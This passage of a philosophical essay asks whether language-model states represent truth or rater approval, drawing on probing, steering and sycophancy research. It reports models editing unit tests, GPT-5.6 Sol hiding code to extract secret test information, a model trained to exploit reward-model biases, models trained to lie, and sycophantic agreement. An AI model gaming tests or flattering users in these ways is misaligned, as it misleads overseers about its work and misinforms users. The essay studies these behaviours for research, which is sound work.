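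*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a record of rewards doesn't show who evaluated an action or by what criteria. It contrasts human judgement with a sandbox, a closed test environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. The scorer rewards completion even when a person would have objected. Automatic checks can therefore remove the gap between what raters like and what is true, but open another between passing the check and doing what the check's designers wanted.

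Redwood's cheating models are an example of the second gap. Their rewards came entirely from unit tests, with no human rater involved, and they learned to edit the tests. Released models exploit checks too. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR had never detected a higher rate of cheating in a public model with the same test set-up.

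When a model alters its tests, its code passes whether or not the code is correct. Correctness therefore can't explain why the state that helps the model alter the tests persists. If reward counts as success, then under Millikan's rule that state would be about what passes the tests. Under Neander's rule, it would be about some feature of the files the model reads, such as the name of a test file.

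Even when a model passes a check without cheating, it may not have used the ability the check was meant to reward. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* examined two problems that each have a single best solution: choosing activities that fit into a schedule, and finding the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. Training on checked solutions improved the scores, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb rather than teaching the model new ways to reason.

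An experiment on mathematics tested whether the correctness of the rewards mattered at all. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* lists how much Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a small open model, gained on a standard set of 500 problems after training with different rewards:

| What earned reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 |
| The answer that the model gave most often | 23.2 |
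| Correct answers to a single example problem | 21.4 |
| Only incorrect answers | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

The argument from post-training holds that states persist because they helped the model to be accurate. For this model, most of the gain would have occurred even if accuracy had not been rewarded. Rewarding correct answers produced a gain only 3.4 points larger than rewarding incorrect ones, and 8.8 points larger than rewarding answers at random. The training probably brought out abilities that the model had acquired in pretraining. If so, pretraining is a better place to look for the functions of the states behind those abilities.

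The finding doesn't extend to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or OLMo 2 7B, two other small open models, which did not make similar gains from all of these rewards. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each model before concluding that checked answers had selected its states for accuracy. The comparison is valuable because, unlike a count of correct answers, it changes the cause of reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

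The gain can also be hard to measure. *in open rlvr improvement depends on the instrument*, a small exploratory study, points out that many open training set-ups use the same code to extract the model's final answer, assign the reward and report accuracy. If the code misses a right answer because of its layout, the model can raise its measured accuracy just by changing the layout. In the study, the same training run looked like a success or a failure depending on how the author measured it.

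When a check is reliable and the model can't tamper with it, reward follows the correctness of the final answer very closely. This raises the same difficulty as infallible raters, because "correct" and "passes the check" fit the same rewards. Sober's distinction helps here, since the answer passes because it is correct, so there is selection for correctness as well as for passing. But a check on the final answer doesn't examine the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number by a faulty argument gets the same reward as one that reasons properly. The states behind the argument may therefore have been useful to the model without ever tracking whether the argument's steps were valid.

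## What do measurements inside models show?

A model that repeats a popular myth may have failed to detect that the myth is false, or it may have detected this and repeated the myth anyway. The answer is the same in both cases, but the activations behind it might differ. Lettvin and colleagues had to study the frog's optic nerve one fibre at a time, whereas researchers with a language model's parameters can record every activation as it processes a text and alter an activation to see how the output changes.

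### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations alone. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear kind for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and others later applied it to truth in language models. It computes

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

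where x is the activation vector, σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and θ and b are numbers that the probe learns. The numbers in θ define a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along it, the closer the output is to 1.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to build a probe for truth. Researchers run statements labeled true or false through the language model, record the activation at the end of each statement, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. They use the end because the model processes text from left to right. In "The earth is round", for example, only the activation at "round" can reflect the whole sentence.

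A probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Goldstein and Levinstein explain this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and a powerful enough probe could have worked out the board from those.

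The experimenters tested this possibility by changing the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. In language models, researchers often use a similar method called steering, in which they add a vector that points along a probe's direction.

For a teleosemanticist, a successful probe shows that a state carries certain information, and a successful intervention shows that later parts of the model use it, as Shea's theory requires. Neither result shows why training kept the state. Similarly, a doctor can take a patient's pulse from the thump of the heart, although selection did not favour hearts because they thump.

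### Labels and the people who write them

A truth probe learns from labels that people wrote, so their mistakes affect it much as raters' mistakes affect preference tuning. If the labellers believe a popular myth, a direction for "people would call this true" fits their labels better than a direction for truth. If they make no mistakes, the two directions fit equally well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states this problem precisely for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the predictor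 must have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

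| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is there, and the video shows it | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief took it after tampering undetectably with the camera | no | yes | yes |

If training includes only cases like the first two, both reporters get the same score. If it also includes cases like the third, the human simulator scores better because it copies the labeller's mistake. Christiano and colleagues observe that the human simulator is in one sense the correct account of the labels, since a human produced them.

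The direct translator corresponds to truth in preference tuning and the human simulator to approval, and a probe is a very simple reporter. However, eliciting latent knowledge is a different problem from functional indeterminacy. The two reporters are different mechanisms, and anyone who knew that the camera had been tampered with could tell them apart by asking about the diamond. Biologists, by contrast, may agree entirely about how the frog's mechanism works and still disagree about what R represents. Even if developers established that they had a direct translator, they could still ask whether its states had the function of matching the facts or the labels.

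### Searching without labels

One way to avoid the labellers' mistakes is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on logic instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes yes-or-no questions and pairs each one with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the pair is true, so the method looks for a probe whose outputs for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1 and aren't both near a half. The penalty for each question is

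[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 receive a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but receive a penalty of 0.25 for low confidence. Outputs of 1 and 0 receive no penalty.

The team tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the team began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS was still 83.8 per cent accurate on that model. The activations still carried the right answers when the output followed the bad examples, which could not have been found by studying the output alone.

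*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the penalty has no special connection with truth. For any property *h* that a question either has (*h* = 1) or lacks (*h* = 0), such as containing an even number of words, the outputs p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* give a penalty of zero, because they always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Which property the search finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

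Unsupervised probes, which are trained without labels, can detect an irrelevant feature of a prompt instead of the intended one. Researchers showed this by adding distractions to film reviews that the model Chinchilla was processing. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them detected the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review, which the probes then detected. Probes trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model still contained information about whether each review was positive or negative.

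Alice's verdict is hard to distinguish from truth because it has the same logical structure. If she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. The same holds for "raters would accept this", so consistency can't separate truth from approval. Farquhar and colleagues also expect language models to have many states that track people's beliefs, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think helps predict what they write.

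The experiment contains a small version of the frog problem, because two descriptions of what the probe detected fit all its outputs. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may have detected whether the word in Alice's verdict was the same as the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice's opinion was.

### Directions for truth

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't guarantee that it will work either. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe and tested it on statements containing "not". They trained probes on several topics, using activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B. A last-layer probe was right on 83 per cent of ordinary scientific facts but only 41 per cent of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Five of their six tests on negations came out below chance. Adding negated statements about a different topic to the training data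 raised accuracy to between 53 and 63 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. One candidate is how closely the words are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements designed to separate truth from features like this one. The statements were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, and those about cities and translations also had negated versions. In LLaMA-2-70B, the more probable statements about cities tended to be true (a correlation of 0.85), but the more probable negated ones tended to be false (−0.63), because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". In the two larger LLaMA-2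 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish translations as true or false.

A recent recheck makes this kind of transfer more impressive. The probes were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone gives chance accuracy (0.50) on this test, while the probes reach 0.96 and 0.99. So the state these probes found can't be about any simple feature of wording that the two sets share.

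The trouble with negation also depends on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes from layers 4 to 10 separate true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly but get the negated versions backwards, and that the problem disappears in the middle layers. Probing early layers can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used late layers.

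Marks and Tegmark also showed a model some Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one, and shifted the model's activations along a probe's direction. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it marked true ones, or marked true statements FALSE as confidently as it marked false ones.

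| Direction added to LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| From true and false statements about cities: difference between the average activations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| From the same statements: an ordinary fitted probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| From likely and unlikely text: difference between the average activations | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions classified the translations about equally well, but the model's answers depended much more on the first. A theory that requires a state to be used therefore gives a reason to prefer the first direction, even though the second carries much the same information. The third row casts some doubt on the claim that the model was using truth, because that direction came from text that states no facts. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among these translations, so shifting one may have much the same effect as shifting the other.

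Marks and Tegmark say that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" because all the statements they test are uncontroversial. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that probes like theirs probably capture the overlap between the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) partly separates them, using a probe that distinguishes falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. This probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth, so the model seems to represent past belief separately from truth. Present belief is harder to separate from truth because people rely on it when they label statements as true.

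### Truth, agreement and praise

Work on sycophancy offers a better way to separate truth from approval, because the experimenter can control what the user believes. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) had a user state an answer to a simple problem, such as 18 − 12, and then ask the model for its own. They counted agreement as genuine if the user's answer was correct and sycophantic if it was wrong. They also varied whether the reply praised the user. They used only problems that the model solved when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance can't explain the wrong answers.

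The direction for each behaviour is the average activation with it minus the average activation without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout.

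They then steered along each direction and measured how often the model showed each behaviour. The figures are averages over the layers at which they intervened.

| Model and direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Qwen3-30B, genuine agreement | 8.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B, praise | 9.3 points | 0.4 points |
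| LLaMA-3.1-8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 points | 0.6 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, genuine agreement | 7.6 points | 2.2 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, praise | 38.8 points | 7.9 points |

The separation was weaker but still present on questions that invite common misconceptions, where steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour.

Both kinds of agreement repeat what the user said, so a state that tracked only whether the reply would please the user would be the same for both. The middle layers must therefore carry some information about whether the user is right. This is good evidence against the view that everything in a sycophantic model is about approval, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate state for deference. Sycophantic agreement is agreement with a false claim, so its direction might combine a state for agreement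 with a state for truth. Also, because of how Vennemeyer and colleagues chose their problems, the correct answer was always the one the model would otherwise have given.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports an experiment on the model Gemma-3 that separated truth from deference in another way. Steering along a direction for truthfulness made the model's answers more accurate but no more resistant to a user's challenge. Steering along a direction for sycophancy made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer and hardly affected its accuracy. This resembles the imaginary model discussed in connection with Shea, in which one state picks out the true answer and another overrides it when raters would prefer the myth. If Gemma-3 is organised this way, Shea's theory can assign the two states different contents, even if both helped to win approval.

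Other attempts at separation have failed. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy also made a model agree less with correct statements, even though sycophantic agreement and agreement with correct statements occupied different regions of its activation space. The steering failed to separate them because its direction, which came from a general contrast between agreeing and disagreeing, overlapped equally with both regions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable linear direction for giving in to pushback in either model, so the separation may not be available in every model.

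*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey, suggests that looking for a single truth state may be a mistake. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes for one kind worked well on the others. The researchers also tested these probes on sycophancy in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user who claimed expertise had suggested an answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own.

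The truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The model may have been persuaded by the user's doctorate in mathematics, which is some evidence that the user is right, and come to represent the user's answer as true. But a probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, worked well on each of them, so the activations did differ between the two classes.

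Ying and colleagues conclude that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. Steering along the specific ones made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general one made performance slightly worse. So although the general direction best fits the word "true" and carries information about truth, the model may not use it. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, a state that nothing uses does not represent truth, however well a probe can read truth from it. The subject-specific states are better candidates, but their contents would be narrower, such as "this is a correct definition".

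### From present use to past selection

Only a model's training history can show why training kept a state, and a few studies provide relevant evidence. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model to find out how predicting text could produce a truth direction. In its training data, statements tended to occur with others of the same truth value. The model first memorised individual facts, and its activations began to separate true statements from false ones only much later. This separation then improved its predictions.

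Checking whether a writer's first statement is true can help a model predict the second. If half of all writers got everything right and half got everything wrong, a model that checked the first statement against what it had memorised could predict the second almost perfectly. Without this check, it could give the true version of the second only a 50 per cent chance.

A teleosemanticist needs this kind of explanation because it identifies the effect for which training retained the state, and that effect doesn't involve raters. Ravfogel and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in real pretrained models. But the explanation doesn't settle the state's content. The prediction succeeds if the rest of the text is accurate, so Millikan's rule might make the state about the writer's reliability rather than the statement's truth. The state also depends on what the model memorised. If most of the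 training text had repeated a myth, the model would have memorised the myth and treated writers who denied it as unreliable.

Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B, which had only been through pretraining, but 0.62 in the chat version, which had also been through post-training. Post-training had moved the states involved in sycophancy away from the ones involved in other falsehoods. That fits the idea that rewards for agreeing with users gave those states a separate function. However, post-training also includes training the model to imitate sample answers, and the comparison doesn't show which part caused the change.

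Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the training history themselves. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models that had been trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Probes that had worked when a prompt told a model to lie did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning was right 82 per cent of the time, but this figure overstates its accuracy because the models were selected for revealing their beliefs in their reasoning. A direction that marks falsehood in a model with one training history may therefore fail to mark it in a model with another, including the same model after further training.

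In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models. The experimenters know that certain features earned reward whether or not they improved the answer, so truth can't explain why training kept the states that produce those features. Suppose a probe found a state that occurs when an answer could include one of these features, and suppressing the state stopped the model from adding the feature. The researchers would then know what information the state carries, how the model uses it and why training kept it. If reward counts as success, Millikan's rule implies that the state is about what the reward model scores highly. Neander's rule implies that it is about whatever in the prompt triggers it, such as a request for a recipe. Further measurements couldn't decide between the two, because the theories agree about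 everything a measurement could reveal.

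## Does it matter if the content is indeterminate?

A teacher writes to a chatbot, "I'm telling my class that astronauts on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. That's right, isn't it?" The chatbot says yes. The claim is a popular myth, so the answer is false. Whether anything inside the model is also mistaken depends on what its states are about.

### One answer, two diagnoses

The state that pushes the model towards endorsing the claim is mistaken if it is about truth, but correct if it is about approval, because the teacher believes the myth and likes the answer. So if it is about approval, the model gives a false answer even though this state is correct.

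| What happens | The answer | A state about truth | A state about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model endorses the myth to a teacher who believes it | false | mistaken | correct |
| The model endorses the myth to a teacher who knows better and is testing it | false | mistaken | mistaken |
| The model tells a teacher who believes the myth, and resents correction, that it is a myth | true | correct | mistaken |

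The last row is odd because the only true answer comes from a state that is wrong if it is about approval. If the state is about the leading wording of the question, it is correct whenever that wording is present. Similarly, on Neander's theory, a healthy frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet.

The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. If the state is about truth and is mistaken, the natural remedy is better information, such as an encyclopaedia entry in the prompt. If it is about approval and is correct, better information about the Wall may not help, and the developers should change what they reward. The diagnosis also affects how we describe the model's conduct. If another of its states registers that the claim is a myth, the answer looks less like an honest mistake and more like an attempt to please the teacher. It still wouldn't follow that the model lied, because lying also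 requires an intention to mislead.

But developers could try both repairs and keep whichever worked without deciding what the state is about, so settling its content may seem unnecessary.

### Bergman's indeterminacy realism

Bergman defends a position of this kind, which he calls indeterminacy realism. On this view, some states really do have indeterminate content. A theory that gives no basis for choosing between "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food" as the content of the frog's state R therefore describes R correctly.

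Bergman's 2021 paper compares R with vague words. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, yet people use "bald" successfully because its possible meanings fall within a limited range. He contrasts this with Saul Kripke's problem about rules. Someone's past sums may fit addition but also fit "quus", a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers and differs for larger ones. If past use were the only guide to meaning, any future answer would fit some rule, and the plus sign would mean nothing. Bergman argues that R is like "bald", since teleosemantics excludes most candidates and leaves a short, orderly list. A talking frog could still plan a meal after hearing a sentence with R's range of meanings.

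He later gave up this support for the view. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness "cannot carry this weight". If "my mother is tall" had many precise contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm" and "at least 180.0 cm", the list of contents would need a sharp first and last member, but "tall" seems to have no such limits. R, by contrast, clearly meets the basic theory's conditions for each of its contents.

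His other argument, which develops a sketch by Papineau, starts from the disagreement over the frog. Theorists agree that R isn't about distant helicopters, but they disagree about which content a successful theory should give it. Those who want content to make sense of behaviour prefer "food" or "fly", and those who want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart prefer "small dark moving thing". Bergman thinks both camps have identified real norms that R gets from its history, and that they disagree only about which norm deserves the name "content". He suggests giving the name to all of them, so that R has several contents at once.

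The disagreement is weaker evidence than Bergman needs, because philosophers also disagree for generations about questions that have answers. One camp may have the wrong idea of what content is for. Bergman replies that no neutral test shows which camp that would be. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing between the camps, but it doesn't establish that there is no correct choice.

Bergman doesn't discuss language models, but his view clearly applies to the chatbot. On his view, the endorsing state has both contents, so it is mistaken about truth and correct about approval. His 2024 paper allows for this because it treats a state as correct to the extent that its circumstances resemble those of past successes, and the resemblance may hold in one respect but not another.

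The frog's targets can nearly be ranked by how closely they resemble past successes, because a fly has everything a pellet has and is also nutritious. Truth and approval can't be ranked this way. A myth that raters accept resembles past successes in being approved, while a truth that they reject resembles them in being true.

Bergman also requires that a state's several contents complement each other. "There is a speck" and "there is an insect" can both be true, and together they give more information about R than either does alone. "There is an insect" and "there is no insect" don't complement each other, because they are contradictory. Truth and approval meet the requirement, since a claim can be both true and welcome. But on a question affected by a myth, no answer is both, and we can't predict which answer the model will give from the fact that the state has both contents.

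More helpfully, Bergman suggests scoring each candidate on how well the state indicates it and on how much sense the behaviour makes if it holds. We can apply this to two states from the earlier example of 1,000 questions, one that follows the truth and one that repeats the myth on 60 questions, counting reward as the measure of sense:

| | Truth-following state | Myth-repeating state |
|---|---|---|
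| Chance that the endorsed claim is true | 100% | 94% |
| Chance that raters approve of it | 90% | 96% |
| Average reward when the claim is true | 0.90 | about 0.96 |
| Average reward when raters approve | 1 | 1 |

The truth-following state is like the frog's. It indicates truth better than it indicates approval, but approval better explains what the model does. The myth-repeating state indicates approval better than truth, and approval also better explains the model's behavior. An indeterminacy realist could therefore say that both states have two contents and still hold that approval is the better description of the myth-repeating one.

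Bergman borrows from Frances Egan to explain why scientists nonetheless attribute single contents. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that we always attribute content for pragmatic reasons, as a gloss on features of the mind that are not themselves about anything. Bergman accepts the pragmatism but insists that the several contents are real. For him, a developer explaining a model's high ratings may say that a state represents approval, while an auditor explaining the model's accuracy may say that the same state represents truth. Neither would be wrong, though they could easily think they disagreed.

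### Do a model's states engage in enough inference?

Bergman doesn't think human beliefs are indeterminate in this way. He argues that a state's content becomes more definite the more the state takes part in inference, and he considers both the inferences that produce a state and those that use it.

When inference produces a state, no single trigger can be its content, as Dretske argued about learning. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things that appear after the pop of a BB gun. If R meant "small dark moving thing", this frog would have learned to ignore the things R is about. It makes more sense to say that R was about something edible all along and that the frog got better at recognising it. However, Schulte's worry about functions that change with learning applies here too.

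Bergman identifies the content of a state used in inference with the condition that all its uses require, much as Papineau does for the kimu. The belief that it is raining may lead someone to take an umbrella, close a window or cancel a picnic, and all of these make sense only if it is raining.

The chatbot's endorsing state meets only half of this standard. It may arise from many sorts of evidence, but as described so far it has one use, which is to make the answer more favourable to the claim. In that respect it is like R. An experimenter could continue the conversation to find out whether it does more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that classifying something as a dog supports the inference that it is an animal. Similarly, representing it as true that the Wall is visible from the Moon should affect what the model concludes about the astronauts'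 photographs, or about whether an eye could make out something so narrow from so far away. If the model reasons correctly about all these matters and still says yes to the teacher, the endorsing state does not support the inferences that a belief about the Wall would.

Some states in current models probably meet both halves of the standard, since a model that works through a problem in several steps has to use the same intermediate result in different ways. But states about approval can take part in inference too. The late o3 checkpoint recalled what various authorities wanted and worked out how to act on it. Inference may therefore make a state's content determinate, but that content may be about what a grader will accept rather than what is true.

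Content is also hard to determine for claims far from anything in the state's history. Martínez argues that teleosemantics can't give a determinate content to the belief that there was food inside the volcano Pinatubo during an eruption, because no ancestor's success could have depended on such a belief. Bergman is more optimistic but leaves the defence for later. The same problem arises in language models for claims that no rater could assess, such as a step in a proof too long for anyone to follow. Past ratings don't show how the state's rule extends to such claims.

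### Can a science of content ignore the problem?

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the traditional worries about determinacy as metaphysical, and consider them misguided once we see theories of content as scientific, explanatory theories. They cite Shea and an earlier paper in which Coelho Mollo treats representation as part of an idealised model. Such models fit their subjects only partly. An astronomer who treats the Earth as a point doesn't need to say where on the Earth the point is, and a biologist who says that R represents prey may not need to say exactly which content R has.

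This is a fair reply about the frog. Millikan and Neander assign different contents to R, but both expect the frog to snap at pellets, and a biologist can use either description without making a false prediction.

Truth and approval differ because they can lead to different predictions. If the teacher's message includes an encyclopaedia entry that corrects the myth and a remark that the entry must be wrong, the entry should weaken a state that responds to truth, while the remark should sustain one that responds to approval. An explanatory theory can't treat this difference as metaphysical. In their 2026 post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks must explain how error is possible and help predict what happens when we intervene on a state.

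Defenders of the argument from post-training could answer that experiments will settle the cases that matter, and that the rest aren't worth worrying about. This is the best version of their reply, but it weakens their argument, which relies on the premise that judges rank answers by truthfulness. If we need experiments to decide between truth and approval, that premise is not enough, and someone has to examine the trained model.

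The importance Coelho Mollo and Millière give to history also makes it hard for them to dismiss a question about content on the grounds that experiments can't settle it. On their view, two models with identical parameters can differ in content because of their histories, even though the models would respond identically to every intervention. They therefore accept differences in content that no experiment on the models could reveal.

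### Contents that match no human concept

Perhaps neither "truth" nor "approval" is the right description. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien", because its training history and conditions for success differ so much from ours. A model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match the categories people use.

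For example, a reward model might give high scores to claims that are widely repeated, fairly specific and reassuring to the person asking. A state that tracked this mixture would often occur for true claims and for welcome ones, but no ordinary word describes the mixture. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, reports another departure from the usual candidates, Ruyant's view that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions and not the world.

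Content can be unfamiliar without being indeterminate. The mixture could be the state's single, definite content, which would seem indeterminate because people were trying to choose between two descriptions that both nearly fit. Probes could easily encourage this mistake, since a truth probe only has to match its labels. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a mapping between internal states and some state of affairs doesn't show that the model represents that state of affairs. Models with different architectures may have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

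The suggestion is also easy to abuse. If any mixture of features can be a content, we can always describe one that fits every occasion on which the state occurs, so the state never misrepresents anything. Bergman considers a similar problem in the frog's case, where "an insect before a certain date, or a pellet after it" fits the whole history of R up to that date. He thinks teleosemanticists may rely on a distinction between natural and artificial resemblances to exclude such contents. But people draw that distinction with human concepts in mind. Anyone who thinks a model's contents are alien needs another way to draw it, perhaps by showing that the proposed mixture predicts the model's behaviour in new cases better than "truth" or "approval" does.

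### Are the states about anything?

Cojocariu would reject the choice of contents because he denies that teleosemantics applies to language models. He argues that the theory tacitly requires selection to work through the system's own contact with the world, as it does for a frog, and not through raters' judgements of text. Nobody noticed this requirement because animals had always met it.

Cojocariu adds that a frog's detector depends on what is in front of the frog now, and stops firing if the fly leaves, whereas a model's states depend on text that people wrote earlier. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because there it means a lethal lack of air, but the model still recommends stepping outside for some fresh air. In his view, a model's states can have causes in the world without putting the model in touch with it.

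The Mars case shows that the model's information is out of date, not that its states are about nothing. A settler who had just woken from a long sleep might give the same bad advice, and we would say they had a false belief about the air. Models also don't always work from old text alone, since a settler could type in a pressure reading. Reynolds distinguishes two kinds of influence on a model. One is inherited from earlier people's checking and correcting, and the other comes from a live source, such as a measurement or the result of running some code. Cojocariu's objection is strongest where a model has only the inherited kind. His deeper reason for the objection is that an organism's connection with the world consists in lived encounters, which come before language. Readers who don't share that view have less reason to accept his condition on teleosemantics.

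If he is right, the endorsing state has no content that could be indeterminate, and it is neither correct nor mistaken, but the teacher's class will still learn something false.

### What makes the answer false

Grindrod uses Millikan's account of language and Gareth Evans's account of names to explain how an answer can be false whatever the model's states represent. Evans held that each name belongs to a public practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers rely on what others have passed on, as everyone now alive does with "Aristotle". Consumers still use the name to refer to the thing. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. When the chatbot writes "the Great Wall", it therefore refers to the Wall, and its answer is false because of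 facts about the Wall and the Moon.

This requires dropping an assumption, made by Evans and many other philosophers, that a speaker must have certain intentions to use a word meaningfully. Grindrod admits that the difficulty is greatest for words such as "that", whose reference often seems to depend on what the speaker has in mind. In the teacher's case, the question shows what "that" refers to, since "yes, that's right" plainly concerns the claim just made.

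*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite conclusion. One theory it discusses is semantic internalism, on which an expression gets its meaning from the concept a speaker associates with it, so the content of the inner states matters again to whether the answer means anything. A model might use "and" according to the rules of logic, but the word would express conjunction only if the items it joined expressed propositions. Even so, the teacher understands the answer as an English sentence, and that sentence is false. People can therefore call a chatbot's answer an error without a theory of what its states are about.

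Determining whether the model failed to detect the myth or was humouring the teacher would still require knowing about the model's states. But the difference may show up in how those states work, even before anyone agrees on their contents.

The content of an answer also does not determine whether anyone will catch a mistake in it. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a calibrated test with logs and standards that can expose an error, and the other is a model that writes the figure because similar figures are common in such reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases. Reynolds expects human preference feedback to make a model fit the conversation better before it makes the model's answers more open to correction by the facts. A chatbot that looked up the astronauts' reports could discover its mistake about the Wall,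 but one that relied only on its training and the teacher's thumbs-up could not.
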